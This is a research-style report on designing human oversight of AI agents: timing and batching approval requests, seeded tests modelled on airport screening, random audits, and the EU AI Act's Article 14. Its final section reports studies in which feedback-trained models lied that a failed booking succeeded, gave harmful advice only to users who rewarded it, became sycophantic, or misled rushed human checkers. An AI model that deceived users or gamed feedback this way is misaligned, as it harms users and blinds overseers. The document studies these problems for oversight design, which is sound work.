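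### Approving plans and approving steps

Anthropic takes the gap between the 39% of plans and the 3% of permission prompts that Claude Code users reject as a sign that they scrutinise plans more. But a plan contains many decisions. If a user objected to 3% of steps, independently of one another, and rejected any plan that contained an objectionable step, the chance of rejecting a 16-step plan would be

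1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 39%

The same level of attention could therefore produce both figures, so the rejection rates alone cannot show whether attention differed. The calculation does not establish that attention was equal, because real objections are not independent and Anthropic does not report how many steps the plans contained.

People may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to harm. Sending back a plan is an easy way to add a missing detail or ask for a different approach before the agent has done any work, while refusing a single command can halt a job halfway through. To compare how carefully people read plans and permission prompts, researchers would have to randomly assign users to see the same harmful step in one or the other and compare how often each group catches it.

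Showing a plan is still useful because it lets the user correct a misunderstood goal before the agent acts on it. In Zhou's study, checking saved the most time on early errors. If the file-tidying agent proposes to archive every price list that nobody has edited for a year, the employee can change "edited" to "opened", which would protect the sales team's list and many other files.

However, a user who approves a plan still knows little about how the agent will carry it out. The most common fault in Zhou's first study was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and the one it took. In one case, the agent listed a click on July 4th as the start of a trip, but the screen showed July 9th selected. Hossain and colleagues also cite work showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the system executes.

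A plan may also miss facts that the agent discovers only when it opens a folder. Approval should therefore cover only the steps and files described in the plan, and the agent should ask again if it needs to depart from them. Irreversible steps still need a check of the exact action just before it runs.

### Waiting for a natural break

People answer requests better when they are not in the middle of something else. In *More Harm Than Good?*, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) taught 24 people which software permissions were malicious, then showed them permission warnings during a brain scan. Participants handled 22.9% of the warnings wrongly when the warnings appeared while they were trying to remember a seven-digit code. Delaying the warning by a few seconds, until just after they had recalled the code, reduced this to 8.8%, close to the 7.4% when they had no code to remember.

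This timing result is the most relevant to an overseer because it measures whether people gave the right answer. The brain scans also showed less activity in a region that helps people retrieve what they have learned when the warnings interrupted them. Similarly, an employee interrupted while writing a report might know that the sales team uses a file but fail to recall it.

Jenkins and colleagues then tested a real message from Google's Chrome browser, which offered to remove unwanted software, on 856 people doing an online task. They randomly assigned each person to see it at one of nine moments:

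| Moment | Share who ignored the message |
|---|---|
| Waiting for a page to load | 22% |
| Waiting for a file to process | 24% |
| After a video, on first opening a page, or when changing websites | 44–46% |
| While about to close the window | 74% |
| While typing or watching a video | 78–79% |
| While copying a code needed for payment | 87% |

This experiment measured only whether people responded, and dismissing the message counted as a response. Still, it suggests that a daily review should not appear just as the employee is closing the computer to go home.

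Good timing also protects the overseer's other work. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, gave 50 people short tasks such as adding numbers and reading a passage. People interrupted during a task took 3% to 27% longer, made twice as many errors and reported 31% to 106% more annoyance than people who received the same interruptions between tasks. Each task lasted only about half a minute, so the next break always came soon, but an office worker may not reach one for an hour.

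A study of ordinary software work found a similar pattern, but its results are harder to interpret. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional developers for five working days while an assistant offered to improve their code. The developers engaged with 52% of 155 offers made just after they had saved a finished piece of work. Of 39 offers made after they had declined an AI edit, they engaged with 31% and dismissed 62%. Timing alone may not explain the gap, because the offers at the two moments had different content and someone who has just turned down an AI suggestion may not want another.

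Developers also took 45 seconds on average to respond to code the assistant offered unprompted, compared with 101 seconds in conversations they started themselves. Kuo and colleagues consider this a gain in efficiency. In a safety check, a faster response could equally mean people read less.

A higher acceptance rate is ambiguous in the same way. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) notes that developers often dismiss badly timed suggestions without reading them, and describes a system that adjusts the delay based on their responses. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity* cites a result in which this approach raised acceptance from 4.9% to 18.6% over two months. An agent's operator needs people to reject harmful actions as well as accept good ones, so the operator should judge a change in timing by the catch rate.

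The file-tidying agent could reasonably hold a risky action until the employee finishes a document, leaves a meeting or switches programs. If no break comes within a set time, the agent can carry on with other work. It should interrupt at once only when harm is already under way and the employee can stop it.

### Delivering requests in batches

Collecting requests into a few predictable sessions reduces interruptions further. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 237 smartphone users in India. For two weeks, an app delivered each person's notifications on a randomly assigned schedule: as usual, once an hour, three times a day, or not at all.

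People who received their notifications in three batches a day reported better concentration, less stress and higher productivity than those with normal delivery. They also unlocked their phones about a third less often. Hourly batches made almost no difference, except that people felt less interrupted. Switching notifications off did not improve attention and made people more anxious.

Three daily batches also made people worry more about missing important notifications, scoring 3.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.7 under normal delivery. They could always open an app to check for messages early, and an overseer should likewise be able to open the queue between sessions.

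The trial supports two or three sessions a day over hourly ones, but only as a starting point. Nearly all the results are self-reported, and Fitz and colleagues analysed only participants who completed at least three quarters of the surveys. Reading a notification is also different from judging an action. Nobody measured whether batching helped people make correct decisions, or whether the benefits lasted beyond two weeks.

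Session length matters too. At one minute each, 20 requests would take 20 minutes, long enough for much of the vigilance decrement to occur. If the requests were split into three sessions of about seven, each session would end well before that point.

### How batches go wrong

An overseer who sees a list of similar requests may be tempted to approve them all at once. If the employee clicks "approve all" on the day's 20 requests without checking them, an average of 1.6 harmful actions go through and the agent gets 20 approvals to learn from. The operator can remove the "approve all" button for actions that are risky or depend on private knowledge. Where the button remains, the system should record a bulk approval differently from 20 individual ones and leave any request the employee never opened unanswered.

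People can also miss harmful items in a long list. In user studies of an agent that operates a computer, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when the display listed every step with summaries in between. Zhou's participants also found long logs disorienting. Zhou and colleagues suggest grouping the steps under broader headings, so that a user can check half of the work at a time and keep narrowing the search. Finding an error among 28 actions would then take about five checks instead of as many as 28. But this works only if the user can tell which half contains the error, and using an archived price list may leave no visible sign.

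Grouping similar items can make an unusual one easier to spot, and the tutors in the study by Faas and colleagues wanted to review similar conversations together. But the list has to show what makes the item unusual. In a column of 30 old price lists, the employee can spot the one the sales team uses only if the column shows when people last opened each file. Putting the riskiest requests first also helps, because the employee reviews them before getting tired and may not finish the list.

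Damage can grow while a batch waits for review, even if the agent has stopped working. If the agent archives the price list on Friday afternoon and the next review is on Monday afternoon, the sales team will look for the file on Monday morning, before the review. Later work can also make a reversible action hard to undo, for example when colleagues edit a merged document before anyone notices that it contains the wrong figures.

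Each request needs a deadline, based on when the harm would begin or when the action would become difficult to undo. The agent should include the request in the last session before that deadline. If no answer arrives in time, it should not take a proposed action, and it should reverse one it has already taken if that is still safe. When the employee is on holiday, requests should go to a named substitute, because unanswered requests would halt the agent's riskier work.

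## Auditing the feedback and the actions nobody flagged

A well-timed request achieves nothing if the employee approves it without reading it, and ordinary records may not show this. Suppose an employee answers all 100 requests in a week, eight of them about harmful actions, and rejects seven. A careful employee might reject four harmful actions and three harmless ones, while a careless one who rejected seven at random would stop 0.56 harmful actions on average. In both cases, the records would show that the employee answered every request and approved 93% of them. Asking employees how confident they feel would not distinguish them either, since the programmers in the silent-defect experiment were confident about most of the defects they missed.

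The operator has to compare the answers with something the employee does not control. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020), a guide for companies that pay people to label data, recommends tasks with known answers, having several people label the same item, and random quality checks. The operator can adapt all three to overseeing an agent. A fourth check, watching for changes in how the employee answers, takes less work but is less conclusive.

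### Seeded tests in airport screening

Airports have used seeded tests for decades. Their version, threat image projection, adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A security officer, or screener, who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether it had added one. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the false image. At many airports, screeners who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to the job, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

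The largest study of whether these scores mean anything is by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed almost 1.2 million tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first measured reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from chance. To do this, they repeatedly split each screener's tests into two halves and checked how well the scores on the two halves agreed. Reliability rose with the number of tests as a standard formula predicts:

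new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the original reliability and k is the new number of tests divided by the original number. On average, a screener needed 125 tests in half a year for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups, but the researchers recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect one person, such as compulsory retraining. An overseer who received one test each working day would take about ten months to reach 214, so an operator should not discipline anyone over a few missed tests.

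The team then compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of these items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners caught a larger share of projected images than of real objects, so the scores are better for comparing screeners or tracking them over time than for estimating the share of real threats they would find.

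The scores also became less informative over the four years, because the average catch rate rose towards 90% and left little room for differences between screeners. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images, but the data could not separate these explanations. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

### Writing tests for an agent's overseer

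For the file-tidying agent, the operator could run seeded tests as follows:

1. Collect harmful actions from the agent's past work and write new versions with different files, folders and dates.
2. Ask someone who knows the files to confirm that each test has a clear right answer.
3. Insert the tests at random moments, in the same format as other requests, and count them towards the feedback budget.
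4. Block the action whatever the employee answers, and keep the answer out of the agent's training data.
5. Tell the employee the result once the answer is final.

For example, the system could ask the employee whether to archive a price list that the sales team uses and that the agent has no plan to archive. The request would show the file's real usage history, and the right answer would be "leave it".

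Research on data labelling supports the second and third steps. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) argues that test items need certain answers, because people disagree on doubtful ones for reasons unrelated to effort. It adds that test items should match the real ones in format and distribution, so that people treat both alike. These two aims conflict, because harmful actions with a certain answer are probably easier to recognise than other harmful actions. A catch rate measured on them is therefore likely to be somewhat too high.

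The same paper recommends between a few tens and a hundred test items, since workers can game a smaller set. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers spot and flag test items that keep reappearing from a small pool. It also cites a rule of thumb that the number of tests should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker gives. At 20 requests a day, the employee answers 400 in a month of 20 working days, which gives 20 tests, or one a day. But the rule is meant for estimating how good a worker is, and detecting a decline takes many more tests.

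### How many tests it takes to detect a decline

Suppose the operator wants to know whether the catch rate has fallen between two periods. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (known as 80% power), the number of tests needed in each period is about

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (a − b)²

where a and b are the two catch rates and m is their average. A fall from 50% to 30% takes about 90 tests per period. At one test a day, each period would last three months, or more than four if the employee works only on weekdays. A fall from 50% to 40% would take almost 390 tests per period, about a year and a half of working days.

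Pooling overseers' results makes this much faster. Ten employees who each receive one test a day provide 90 tests in nine working days. But the pooled figure is an average, so it can hide one person's failure. If one of the ten stopped reading and the other nine stayed at 50%, the average would fall only to 45%.

An operator with a single overseer can use a cruder alarm, such as investigating whenever the overseer misses six tests in a row. At a catch rate of 50%, this would cause a false alarm about once every 126 tests, or every six months. If the rate fell to 30%, the alarm would sound after 25 tests on average, or five weeks. Six straight misses are a good reason to run extra tests, though they do not prove that the rate has fallen.

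### Tests that people recognise

A test measures attention only if it looks like an ordinary request. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images and found that 34% looked unrealistic. Some threats overlapped other objects in impossible ways, and others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected onto bags. An office test that asked to delete the whole payroll folder would be equally unrealistic.

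Recognisable tests inflate the measured catch rate and make a decline harder to detect. Suppose the employee recognises 34% of tests and always rejects them, but catches only half of the rest. The measured catch rate would be 67%. If the employee's real catch rate then dropped from 50% to 30%, the measured rate would drop only to 54%. The operator would need about 214 tests per period to detect the change, compared with about 90 if the employee recognised none of them.

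Operators also have to decide how much to tell overseers about the tests. Secret tests would measure ordinary behaviour better, but an employee who discovered them might resent the deception and stop taking odd requests seriously. The airport screeners in Buser's study knew that the system was testing them. An operator can announce that tests exist, explain how it will use the results, and keep only the tests' timing and content secret.

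Buser and colleagues warn that immediate feedback can mislead screeners who see threats only in tests. Once these screeners learn that no test image is present, they may assume the bag is safe. If the employee rejects a request and learns that it was not a test, the rejection should stand until someone has checked the action. The employee should not be able to reject a request just to find out whether it is a test.

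Covert tests with real objects help counter this assumption, and they cover parts of the job that projected images do not, such as searching bags by hand. The office equivalent would be a decoy document, harmless and backed up. Two colleagues could open it every Monday for a month while the operator watched whether the agent archived it, whether it asked first, and whether anyone reported the loss. Unlike a seeded request, this would also test whether people flag problems without being asked.

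### Whether tests make people more attentive

People miss more targets when targets are rare, so adding tests could improve attention as well as measure it. In simulated video surveillance, people missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours, and 25% when threats were more frequent, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*.

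But the number of misses can fall simply because people report more of everything. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) asked students and other young adults to search noisy images for faint shapes, which appeared in 4% of cases. In one arrangement, two people checked each image. In the other, one person did, and the researchers openly added test images so that 44% of the images that person saw contained a target. When the shapes resembled tumours, the second arrangement produced more correct detections and more false ones, while the ability to tell images with a target from those without stayed about the same. Because the arrangements also differed in the number of people, the result doesn't isolate the effect of testing.

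Other researchers have tried short bursts of frequent targets. Chen and Howe report that these also made people more willing to say that a target was present, but that the effect wore off within a few dozen images. In one study of cell specialists screening for cervical cancer and another of baggage screeners, bursts also improved the ability to tell targets from non-targets.

One test a day would probably have little effect on the file-tidying employee's behaviour, because it raises the share of harmful requests only from 8% to about 13%. An operator who adds many more tests should watch for a rise in wrong rejections.

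### Random review of actions nobody flagged

Seeded tests measure only how well the employee answers requests, so they can't reveal harm in the hundreds of actions that never led to one. To find that harm, an auditor has to randomly sample the logged actions that nobody rejected or flagged, including those that ran without approval and those that the automated reviewer or the employee approved.

The auditor should look at each action a week or two later, when its effects have had time to appear, and with more information than the employee had. For an archived file, the auditor would check who used it before the move and whether anyone has searched for it since, and ask those people if in doubt.

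An audit that finds no harmful actions doesn't rule out a low rate of harm. If a share r of actions are harmful, the chance of finding none in n random checks is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when r is about 3 ÷ n, so an auditor who checks 300 actions and finds no harm can rule out only rates above about 1%, which is twice the actual rate in the file-tidying example. At the actual rate of 0.5%, the auditor would find nothing 22% of the time. Ruling out that rate would take about 600 checks that find no harm, or 20 hours at two minutes each. An auditor who recognises only half of the harms would need twice as many checks.

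Sampling by kind of action can find a blind spot with less work. In the earlier example, the agent archived 16 files a day that it wrongly scored as safe, and 2.5% of these were still in use. A random sample of 300 actions would include about 12 such files, giving a 26% chance of finding at least one in use. Checking 120 of the archived files instead would raise that chance to 95%. The operator still needs some checks spread over all actions, because the next blind spot may be in a category that nobody suspects.

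### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many in a second catch carry a mark. The same method, capture-recapture, can estimate how many harms escaped two reviewers:

1. Choose a set of actions that both people can review.
2. Have the auditor review them without seeing what the user flagged.
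3. Confirm which reports are real harms, and count those that both people found.
4. Multiply the two people's totals and divide by the number they have in common.

Suppose the user flags 12 harms, the auditor finds 15, and 6 are on both lists. The auditor found half of the user's 12, which suggests that the auditor finds about half of all harms. The total would then be about 30 (12 × 15 ÷ 6). Together they found 21 different harms, which leaves about 9 that neither found.

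The estimate is rough because the counts are small. An overlap of five would have given a total of 36, and an overlap of seven about 26. At a base rate of 0.5%, an auditor would also have to review about 6,000 actions to find 30 harms, which would take 50 hours at 30 seconds each. It is more practical to review 300 past requests, about 24 of which would concern harmful actions. That would take five hours at a minute each, but it would estimate only the harm among requests.

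The larger problem is that the calculation assumes the two people's mistakes are unrelated. If neither knows that the sales team uses old price lists, both will miss every harm of that kind. Ten such harms would raise the true total from 30 to 40 but leave the estimate at 30. More generally, when both people find the obvious cases and miss the subtle ones, their findings overlap more than the calculation assumes, so the estimate is too low. Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which a second searcher tended to miss the same rare targets as the first.

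Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers shows how large the error can be, because the true total is known. The formula uses the commands that the testers and the automated reviewer blocked to estimate a total of 143 × 937 ÷ 137 = 978. That implies that 35 commands got past both, but 110 actually did.

The estimate can also be too high. If the user mainly notices deletions and the auditor mainly checks archiving, their findings will overlap little even if together they find nearly every harm. An operator should treat the result as a minimum only when both people had the same chance to find each harm. An auditor with different knowledge, such as someone from the sales team, is more useful than a second person from the employee's own office, because that auditor may find harms that the formula cannot reveal.

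### Warning signs in how people answer

A system can easily record how long each answer takes and how often answers repeat. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews studies in which people looked at fewer objects when targets were rare and decided more quickly that no target was present. An overseer who has stopped expecting harm may speed up in the same way.

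But speed can also come from practice. Buser's doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023), describes a four-month trial in which screeners checked images for up to an hour at a time. They worked faster as a session went on, but their catch rate fell only when they had many images to check per minute.

Runs of identical answers are just as ambiguous. If the employee normally rejects 5% of requests, a week of 100 approvals in a row would occur by chance only about 0.6% of the time, so it deserves a closer look. But if the agent has improved and only 1% of requests should now be rejected, even a perfect overseer would approve 100 requests in a row 37% of the time.

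These signs are more useful when the operator compares people with their own past behaviour. Dissanayake and colleagues asked programmers to rate, on a five-point scale, how thoroughly they had checked each task. Programmers who gave high ratings had not necessarily checked more than those who gave low ones. But the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed another gave ratings that averaged almost a point higher for the defect they fixed. The operator could therefore ask the employee now and then whether an answer took more or less checking than usual, which seems more informative than asking about confidence.

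Inactivity is a poor sign of inattention. The programmers spent 62% of their time without typing on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. They may have spent the extra time reading and thinking. Eye tracking and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish the two kinds of task.

Suppose the employee took 40 seconds on a typical archiving request in the first month and now takes 15. The operator should respond with extra seeded tests rather than a reprimand, because an employee who learns that fast answers cause trouble can simply leave each request open longer.

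### A schedule, and what to do when the catch rate falls

The operator of the file-tidying agent could combine the checks like this:

| Check | How often | Reason to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded tests | One each working day | Six misses in a row, or a clear fall between periods |
| Answer times and runs | Every week, automatically | Times below half the person's usual for that kind of request |
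| Random review | 60 unflagged actions a week, some from each kind | Any serious harm, or two harms of the same kind |
| Independent double review | 300 past requests every three months | Many more missed harms than last time |

The random review would take two hours a week and cover 300 actions after five weeks. If it finds harmful actions while the employee keeps passing the seeded tests, the employee is probably reading the requests carefully and the agent is asking about the wrong actions. Sending the employee fewer requests would not fix the agent's choice of what to ask about.

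When the employee starts missing tests, the operator should first stop the agent from learning from new answers. Little is lost, because the system can store the answers and use them later if they turn out to be sound. Correcting what the agent has already learned from bad answers is a separate problem. In the meantime, the agent can keep doing safe work, but it should postpone or avoid risky actions that depend on the employee's approval.

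Next, the operator can reduce the number of requests, for example from 20 a day to 10, starting with the kinds that have most often proved harmless. Research on airport screeners supports reducing the load before adding rest. EU rules let screeners view X-ray images for up to 20 minutes before they must take a ten-minute break or switch tasks. In a laboratory test by Buser, one group worked for an hour without stopping, while another took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. The breaks made no difference to performance, and she suggests that airports consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes.

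This seems to contradict Mackworth's clock experiments, in which a break restored much of the lost accuracy. Bags vary and each requires a decision, which may hold people's attention better than a moving clock hand. Buser also found large differences between individuals, and the uninterrupted hour may have been more distressing. A break is still worth trying with an overseer whose misses cluster late in a session.

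Rotation gives the employee a rest and helps show why they missed tests. If a colleague takes over the queue for two weeks and misses the same kinds of test, the requests probably leave out something important, and retraining the employee would achieve little. If the colleague does much better, the employee may need a longer break, more training or different work.

The agent should start learning from the employee again only after the catch rate has recovered. Three tests a day for three working weeks would provide 45 tests, about enough to distinguish a recovered rate of 50% from a fixed limit of 30%. Frequent tests may make the employee more willing to reject, so the operator should check that the rate holds after returning to one test a day.

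### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include safety components of certain products covered by Annex I and systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification. An agent that only tidies office files would probably fall outside both groups.

The consolidated text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, says that people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The provider must either build in the necessary measures or specify them for the organisation that deploys the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

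- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for police, migration, border control and asylum work where they consider the rule disproportionate. If both people tend to miss the same errors, the second confirmation will add less protection than the rule is meant to provide.

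Article 14 does not set a minimum catch rate or require seeded tests. An organisation could warn its overseers about automation bias and give them a stop button without learning whether they notice harm. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty to make people aware of the bias will be hard to enforce, and that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address the design and working conditions that cause it. Audit results would give regulators firmer evidence than training records.

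These requirements do not apply yet because the European Union postponed them in Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. Most high-risk systems already in use by those dates will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

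## Learning from feedback that becomes less reliable

An agent may spend months learning from an overseer's answers and silences before an audit shows that the overseer has become less reliable. Suppose the file-tidying agent causes 40 harms a month, and the employee flags 60% of them in the first month but only 15% in the sixth. Monthly reports fall from 24 to 6, although the agent's behavior hasn't changed. The employee would also have filed six reports if the agent had reduced its harms to 10 a month and the employee still flagged 60% of them.

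### How silence becomes approval

Suppose the agent starts with even odds that a kind of action, such as archiving price lists, is harmful every time. If f is the share of harmful actions that people flag, and nobody flags harmless ones, then after n actions without a flag

chance that this kind is harmful = (1 − f)ⁿ ÷ ((1 − f)ⁿ + 1)

After ten unflagged actions, the chance of harm is 0.01% if the flagging rate f is 60%, but 16% if f is 15%. An agent that still assumes the first month's rate in the sixth month therefore underestimates the chance of harm by a factor of nearly 1,600. At the true rate, it would need about 56 unflagged actions to bring the chance of harm down to 0.01%.

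The two estimates lead to different behaviour. In the budget example, the agent sends a request when the chance of harm exceeds 1%, so it would ask about the next price list at 16% but archive it without asking at 0.01%. At the lower estimate, it would also stop avoiding the harm. If the penalty for a severe side effect is 10 points, the expected penalty is 1.6 points at 16%, enough to justify one extra move, but only 0.001 points at 0.01%.

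Once the agent stops requesting feedback, only volunteered flags can correct it, and one flag may not be enough. Suppose people also flag 1% of harmless actions by mistake, and the employee flags the eleventh archived list. An agent that used the true 15% flag rate for harmful actions would raise its estimated probability of harm to about 77%. An agent that assumed a 60% rate would reach only 0.7%, too low to trigger a request, because it had treated the ten silences as strong evidence of safety.

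But fewer complaints can also reflect real improvement, as Suhr and Artzi found in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (2022). In their card-collecting game, people typed instructions to an agent and pressed a positive or negative button as they watched it move. Over 11 rounds of use and retraining, negative feedback fell from 10.1% of actions to 4.7%. Workers who later reviewed samples found that the agent followed 66.7% of instructions correctly in the first round and 82.1% in the last. Errors fell by 46% and complaints by 53%, so most of the drop in complaints matched a real improvement.

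The researchers could tell this only because they had paid for an independent check. They also ran the first and last versions side by side at the end. The first version now scored 70.4%, so about a fifth of the apparent gain had come from people adapting to the agent.

### Feedback that depends on more than the action

People also judge an action by how the agent behaved before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing green squares. They told each worker that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and scripted its first two walks to match. On the third walk, every dog took the same safe but indirect route. On a scale from −50 to 50, workers gave the first step of this route an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been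 alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

An overseer's standards could shift in the same way with each release of an agent. After a version that deleted important files, the overseer may consider a misplaced price list too minor to report, but after a month of faultless tidying, they may complain about it.

Trainers in earlier studies also gave less feedback as training went on. MacGlashan and colleagues offer two explanations: the agent needed less correction, or the trainers were tired. Their algorithm, COACH, builds in the first explanation by treating feedback as a comment on

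advantage = value of this action − average value of what the agent normally does

Under COACH, a good action's advantage shrinks to zero as the agent adopts it. Silence leaves the agent's behavior unchanged, so fading praise does no damage. An older method, TAMER, instead treats each piece of feedback as a measure of what the action is worth. In one test, a robot had learned from many quick rewards to stay still when it saw a ball. After one weaker reward for staying, it drove off, because the weaker reward had lowered its estimate of what staying was worth. COACH avoids this problem when praise fades, but it cannot replace missing complaints, so an agent that causes harm and gets no feedback will keep doing the same thing.

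Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, tested how agents learn when feedback arrives late, goes missing or ends. Simulated observers told an agent whether each move took it closer to its goal in a maze or a taxi game. Adding prompt feedback to the game's own score helped the agent learn, but the benefit disappeared when most of the feedback came a step or two late. In another test, feedback ended after 30 rounds of play, and an agent that relied on it alone stopped improving.

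The team's own method keeps separate estimates of the game score (Q) and human approval (H), and picks the action with the highest value of

a × Q + b × H

The weight b starts at 1 and shrinks by 0.01% at every step, so the agent relies on people early and on the score later. This works in a maze because the agent can eventually learn the best route from the score. The same decay would be dangerous for feedback about side effects, because the objective leaves them out. At 400 actions a day, a warning about the price list would lose half its weight after about 17 working days and 98% after 100, even if nobody had withdrawn it.

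### Whether people's judgements drift

Annotators label or compare examples used to train models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists annotator drift among the common errors in such data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits.

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, studied three students who labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, over roughly ten weeks. Agreement among the students fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the students also gave increasingly long runs of the same label, which may mean that they had stopped considering each tweet. The students worked faster over time, but speed did not predict disagreement.

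The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the students' answers. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute and 0.65 when their answers were more than a day apart. But the long gaps came mostly in later batches, when the students also had tests and deadlines, so the effects of delay, fatigue and outside pressure are hard to separate. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of quality, because careless labellers can agree on a wrong answer.

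Other annotators have been more consistent. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, hid 80 repeated items among those that two annotators judged. One annotator gave 61 of them the same label both times and the other gave 67 the same label, and few of the changes involved the "annoying" category. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose between two batches done on different days but stayed flat within each. An operator could check for consistency in the same way, by asking again about an old action whose circumstances have not changed.

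Annotators can be inconsistent even when their feedback has not drifted. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. The typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs in one dataset and about a third in another. Some of these gaps may be justified, since similar prompts can deserve different scores, but a system that attributed every changed answer to fatigue would often be wrong.

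Labellers can pass attention checks and still become less accurate as they work. Mou and colleagues found nine image labellers who had passed the official checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. The team searched for labellers with this pattern, so chance probably accounts for part of the decline.

### Agents that exploit weak feedback

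An agent can learn to exploit careless feedback without planning to deceive, because training removes the behaviour that people flag and leaves the rest. Suppose the file-tidying agent wrongly deletes 20 files and wrongly archives another 20 each month, and people flag 60% of the deletions but only 5% of the archiving. If training stops all the harmful deletions, flags fall by 92%, from 13 a month to one, while the number of harmful actions only halves, from 40 to 20.

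Training can also teach a model new ways to hide failure. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users. In one test, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed with an error the user could not see. Honest reports of the failure tended to receive bad ratings, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded.

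In a therapy-style test, only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to identify these users from their described character and gave them harmful advice while treating the others properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some tests and backfired in others. In the booking test, it stopped the lies, but the trained model began steering users away from booking. The users were simulated, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected problems, so the results show that training can produce these behaviors but not how often it does.

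A real case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

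*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found in an experiment that satisfaction rose while honesty fell after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. More than 80% of the trained model's responses received the top rating, a 48% increase, but the model also used more empty rhetoric, evasive wording and unverified claims.

The evidence that RLHF teaches models to mislead careful reviewers is weaker. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people only a few minutes to check answers about long stories or computer programs. After RLHF, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points for the stories and 18.3 for the programs, while the models became barely more accurate.

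Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious faults in the original paper's training. The software cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 86–88% of the questions, and the system that scored its answers did not see the stories at all. With a newer model and these faults fixed, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study, but their result makes the original figures poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. The faulty setup still resembles oversight by someone who lacks the information to judge a decision. An employee who sees only "Archive 1 old file?" can reward the agent for making a plausible request, but cannot tell whether archiving the file is the right decision.

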